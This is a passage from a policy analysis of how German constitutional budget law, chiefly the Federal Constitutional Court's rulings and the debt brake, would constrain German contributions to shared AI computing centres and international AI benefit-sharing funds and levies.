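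The yearly division can also be quite loose. In a paper on the 2026 budget, the finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen) listed an authorisation of about 223 million euros for World Bank group institutions and assigned 192 million of it to unspecified "future" years after 2029. A computing project could do the same if its payment dates were unknown, but the total would still be fixed. An authorisation with a stated maximum cannot cover a promise to pay a quarter of whatever the project costs, so an overrun would require a new authorisation. As with the American cap on peacekeeping costs, a limit in German law alone would not reduce what Germany owed its partners.

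Parliament cannot avoid these yearly steps by borrowing early and saving the money for later. In 2021 it authorised 60 billion euros of emergency pandemic borrowing that the government turned out not to need. Early in 2022 the Bundestag amended the 2021 budget, after that year had ended, to move the authorisation into a climate fund for use in later years. A group of 197 opposition members sued, using a procedure open to a quarter of the Bundestag's members that nobody had used against the euro rescue. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) declared the amendment void.

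The judges gave several reasons. The Bundestag had not adequately explained how the new spending would help overcome the pandemic emergency, and it had passed the amendment too late. The reason that matters most for long projects is that permission to borrow covers a particular year and normally expires when that year ends. Otherwise one parliament could restrict the choices of the next. The judges applied the same principle to commitment authorisations, which the government may carry over only in exceptional cases. If treaty talks take too long, the Bundestag may have to authorise the German share again.

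Under the judgment, Germany may still commit itself in 2027 to pay 1.25 billion euros a year for six years, because each payment appears in the budget of its own year and counts towards that year's debt limit. But it may not declare an emergency in 2027, borrow 7.5 billion euros and keep the unused credit for a data centre until 2032. EU law is less strict about the EU's own money. The Council's regulation allowed states to meet the August 2026 deadline for EU recovery grants by transferring the funds irrevocably to EuroHPC, which could spend them after the deadline.

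In March 2025 parliament amended the Basic Law to relax the debt brake. The ordinary limit on the federal government's structural deficit is still 0.35% of GDP, now roughly 16 billion euros a year. Germany's 2.5 billion in the worst year of the example would take up about a sixth of that if the government borrowed all of it. But the limit now excludes combined spending above 1% of GDP on defence, civil protection, the intelligence services, the security of information systems and aid to states under unlawful attack. A computing centre for military use or cyber defence might qualify for this exemption, but one for general research would not.

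The amendment also permits a special fund of up to 500 billion euros for additional investment in infrastructure and climate neutrality over twelve years. Its borrowing is exempt from the debt brake, and unlike the transfer of 2022, it has an explicit basis in the Basic Law. The fund's statute includes research and digital infrastructure, so the fund could probably pay for a shared computing centre in Germany. It is less clear whether a centre in another country would count as German infrastructure. The fund makes the money easier to borrow, but the Bundestag would still have to consent to the treaty.

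## Funds for sharing the benefits of AI

A state that helps pay for a joint computing centre gets computing time in return, but a benefit-sharing fund would send most of Germany's money to other countries. Supporters of such funds argue that a few countries and companies will otherwise keep nearly all the income from AI. The UN has proposed a small voluntary fund, while others want AI companies to give up part of their profits or rich countries to share computing power. States could also agree to pay a fixed share of their national output. Here too, we can only infer how the Court would judge any of these funds.

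Generosity is only one motive for these proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for an AI safety treaty, presents benefit sharing as a way to persuade countries without advanced AI industries to sign. It also cites Dennis and colleagues' suggestion that leading countries might join in to win a larger share of the world market.

### The UN's voluntary fund

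In September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a global fund to give every country a minimum of AI capacity. Governments were more cautious and asked the Secretary-General only for voluntary ways to raise the money, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres suggested starting a fund with 1 to 3 billion dollars, mainly from governments and foundations. Over two to four years, the fund would help the countries with the least AI capacity obtain computing power, data and training, and it could close once it had met its goals. Technology companies could also donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising 3 billion dollars would require 6 trillion dollars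 of transactions.

The fund still does not exist. In February 2026 Guterres named a target of 3 billion dollars (UN Geneva, 2026). In July the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for the fund's creation (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Later that month Guterres said he would soon present recommendations (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). The fund was still a proposal on 23 November (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

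Regional plans may move faster. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February. UNDP (2026) described talks in October on moving it from launch to delivery. But Guterres warned in 2025 that several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from.

If Germany contributed 5.692% of 3 billion dollars to the UN fund, matching its share of UN dues, it would pay about 171 million dollars. It has promised far more, 1 billion euros for 2026 to 2028, to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres used as a model. Pledges like these cause no problem under the Court's rules, because the Bundestag approves the money in its own budget and can stop giving without breaking a treaty.

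One of Guterres's ideas would be more binding. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges so that Gavi can spend the money early. If Germany pledged 50 million euros a year for 20 years to an AI fund of this type, the fund might spend most of the 1 billion euros in its first five years. Later parliaments would have to keep paying but would have no say over the money already spent. The Court would probably accept this because the total is fixed and small, but the Bundestag would have to set its conditions before the bonds were sold.

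### Computing power instead of money

At the Barbados summit in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips, Xinhua reported. Contributing chips would cost Germany something even if no money left the budget. If it made 5,000 chips available for a year, that would be 43.8 million chip-hours, worth about 88 million euros at 2 euros an hour. Germany would lose that income if it could otherwise have rented the chips out, and under the 2011 ruling lost revenue counts as a burden just as spending does.

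The Bundestag can control such gifts through existing law. The Federal Budget Code normally forbids the government to transfer federal property, or let others use it, for less than its full value unless the budget allows it. A promise of 5,000 chips for three years therefore looks unproblematic. A promise of 5% of Germany's public computing power would grow only if Germany itself built more. A promise to meet whatever demand poorer countries had would be the difficult case, because Germany could neither predict nor control that demand.

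The UN's scientific panel on AI found that access to AI does not by itself ensure that a country benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and in some of these languages users can bypass safety protections more easily. A useful computing pool would probably also need money for experts and local data, so a treaty that capped only the number of chips could leave much of the cost uncapped.

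### A fixed share or a rising one

The UN's plan does not require states to contribute, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offers an older model for compulsory contributions. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles must share some of the proceeds with other members. It pays 1% of the value of production in the sixth year of production, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7%. Germany joined in 1994, so its parliament has already approved a benefit-sharing formula that rises automatically. However, a country owes these payments only for production it has allowed on its own shelf, and Germany's shelf does not extend beyond 200 nautical miles.

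An AI fund could use a formula that Germany controls much less. Suppose a treaty requires rich members to pay a fixed 0.1% of their output each year. In a second version, the rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points for every 500 billion dollars that AI companies worldwide add to their annual revenue, up to a maximum of 1%. German output is about 4.5 trillion euros, and the federal budget for 2026 is about 524.5 billion euros.

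| Rate | Germany's payment per year, in billion euros | Portion of the 2026 federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the fixed version and the start of the rising one | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | 13.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 22.5 | 4.3% |
| 1%, the maximum | 45 | 8.6% |

Even the fixed payment is nearly half the budget of Germany's development ministry and about ten times what Germany pays the UN in regular and peacekeeping dues. It would probably count as large-scale aid given "in a spirit of solidarity", which needs the Bundestag's specific approval under the Federal Constitutional Court's 2011 ruling.

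Payments that persuade other countries to accept limits on dangerous AI would probably still need parliament's approval, even though Germany would benefit. Supporters might object that Germany would be buying something it wants, not showing solidarity. But Germany also joined the EFSF partly to protect its own currency, and the judges still applied the solidarity rule.

It is less clear what the Bundestag would have to approve. It votes on every ESM loan, but voting on each of a fund's hundreds of small grants would be impractical. A vote every three years on the fund's programme and Germany's payments would work better. The Court accepted less Bundestag control than this for the EU's recovery fund, but it would have less reason to be lenient with a global AI fund, which would have no counterpart to the European Parliament.

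The rising version could cost ten times as much. At a rate of 0.5%, Germany would already pay slightly more than in the government's worst case for the EU's recovery debt. That worst case was very unlikely, but here Germany would pay the maximum if AI companies grew as the treaty anticipated. If only about 10% of the federal budget is freely available, as the Federal Court of Audit estimated in the recovery-fund case, 45 billion would use up most of it. Even so, the Constitutional Court would probably not find a loss of budget autonomy under its lenient test, because the Bundestag could still change taxes and spending laws.

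Whether AI would make Germany rich enough to afford the larger payment depends on where the income goes. The formula is based on worldwide revenue, much of which might go to American and Chinese companies. The federal government collects taxes worth roughly 8.5% of German output. At that rate, AI would have to make the German economy about 12% larger before the extra tax revenue covered the increase in the payment. A formula based on Germany's own income from AI would be much easier to defend, because the payment would rise only when Germany had more to tax.

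### Whether approving a formula is enough

The best defence of the rising formula is that the Bundestag chose it. Members could calculate the highest rate from the treaty and vote no. The judges reasoned similarly about the ESM's capital calls. Many German laws also use formulas. One adjusts pensions every year, and few people think this deprives parliament of control over the budget.

The comparison with pensions omits the important fact that the Bundestag can change the pension formula by statute if pensions become too expensive, but needs the other members' agreement to change a treaty.

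The Federal Constitutional Court said in 2011 that the Bundestag may not agree to an international guarantee or payment mechanism that operates automatically, has no strict requirements or limits on its effects, and is beyond parliament's control once it has started. The judges were thinking of rescue funds, but the passage covers payments as well as guarantees. A formula that raises Germany's contribution every time AI revenue grows is automatic.

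The 1% maximum helps a great deal because the other members of an agency can increase its budget but not German output. The Bundestag could therefore estimate the worst case reasonably well before it agreed, although a maximum in euros would be safer. Without a maximum, the formula would probably fail, since nobody can predict how much AI companies will earn in 2045.

The requirements must also be strict enough that nobody can change the result by redefining the terms. Suppose the fund's board decides that revenue from online advertising counts as AI revenue because AI now selects the advertisements. If this added 1 trillion dollars to the total, the rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points and Germany would owe another 9 billion euros a year. The Bundestag would have approved the formula but not the decision that increased the payment. The treaty itself should define AI revenue and require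 Germany's consent to any change in the definition.

Continuing influence is the hardest requirement to meet. Germany might have one vote among a hundred on how the fund spends the money, and no way to reduce its payments except by leaving. A right to leave at a year's notice would help, as would a rule that the rate cannot rise above 0.3% without a new vote in the Bundestag. That rule would limit Germany's automatic payments to 13.5 billion euros a year.

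But such a vote would undermine the formula's purpose. Poorer countries would want a binding promise now because rich countries may be less willing to share once they know how much money is at stake. If the Bundestag can refuse each large increase, the recipients can rely only on the first 0.3%. The Court's rules protect that freedom to refuse, and no drafting can fully reconcile it with a binding promise. The judges might still treat the 1% maximum like the ESM's ceiling and accept the original vote as sufficient, but they would have good reason to require more than that, because the sum is so large and would be paid every year without an end date.

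### Who sets a levy on AI companies

Benefit sharing could also draw directly on companies' profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. If a company promised half of its profits above 1% of world output (roughly 1.2 trillion dollars) and made 1.5 trillion, it would give away 150 billion. A company might agree to this early because such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs little at first. The clause would not bind the German budget, because the money would come from the company.

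Compulsory levies are another way to finance benefit-sharing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that governments might take about 3% of the revenue from the use of AI models and redistribute it. Governments could do this nationally or agree by treaty to pay the money into an international fund.

Such a levy might reduce German tax revenue without appearing as spending in the budget. Suppose a company earns 10 billion euros of profit in Germany and pays 1 billion of it to the fund. If it can deduct that payment from its taxable profit, Germany loses about 300 million euros at a combined tax rate of roughly 30%. If the treaty lets only the fund tax AI profits, Germany loses the whole 3 billion it would have collected. By the reasoning of the 2011 ruling, the Bundestag would have to consent in advance to any loss that mattered for the budget. The Bundesrat would probably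 have to consent too, because the German states receive part of the tax on company profits.

An international body that set the levy rate itself would raise a further problem. The German Federal Constitutional Court's Lisbon ruling, *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), held that parliament loses its budget power if a supranational body determines the type and amount of levies on citizens to a considerable extent. The court repeated this limit in 2011. Companies would pay an AI levy first, but they might pass it on to customers. A 3% levy on a subscription of 20 euros a month could cost the customer 60 cents a month, and German voters could not remove the officials who had set the rate.

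A small levy on one industry would probably stay below that limit. In 2019 the Court allowed Germany to remain in the EU's banking union. Banks must pay levies into the union's fund for failing banks until it reaches a set target. An AI levy might start out just as narrow but become much broader if AI companies came to earn a large share of all profits. The same 3% would then apply to a major part of the economy, and a body that could also raise the rate would have real power over taxation in Germany.

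The treaty could avoid most of this by fixing a maximum rate and leaving each country to impose the levy by its own statute. Governments already do something similar with the airline ticket charges that help finance Unitaid, a global health organisation. These charges have raised more than 2.5 billion dollars since 2006, according to the United Nations. Under such a treaty, the Bundestag would decide what people and companies in Germany pay, although AI companies might move their profits to countries that chose a lower rate.
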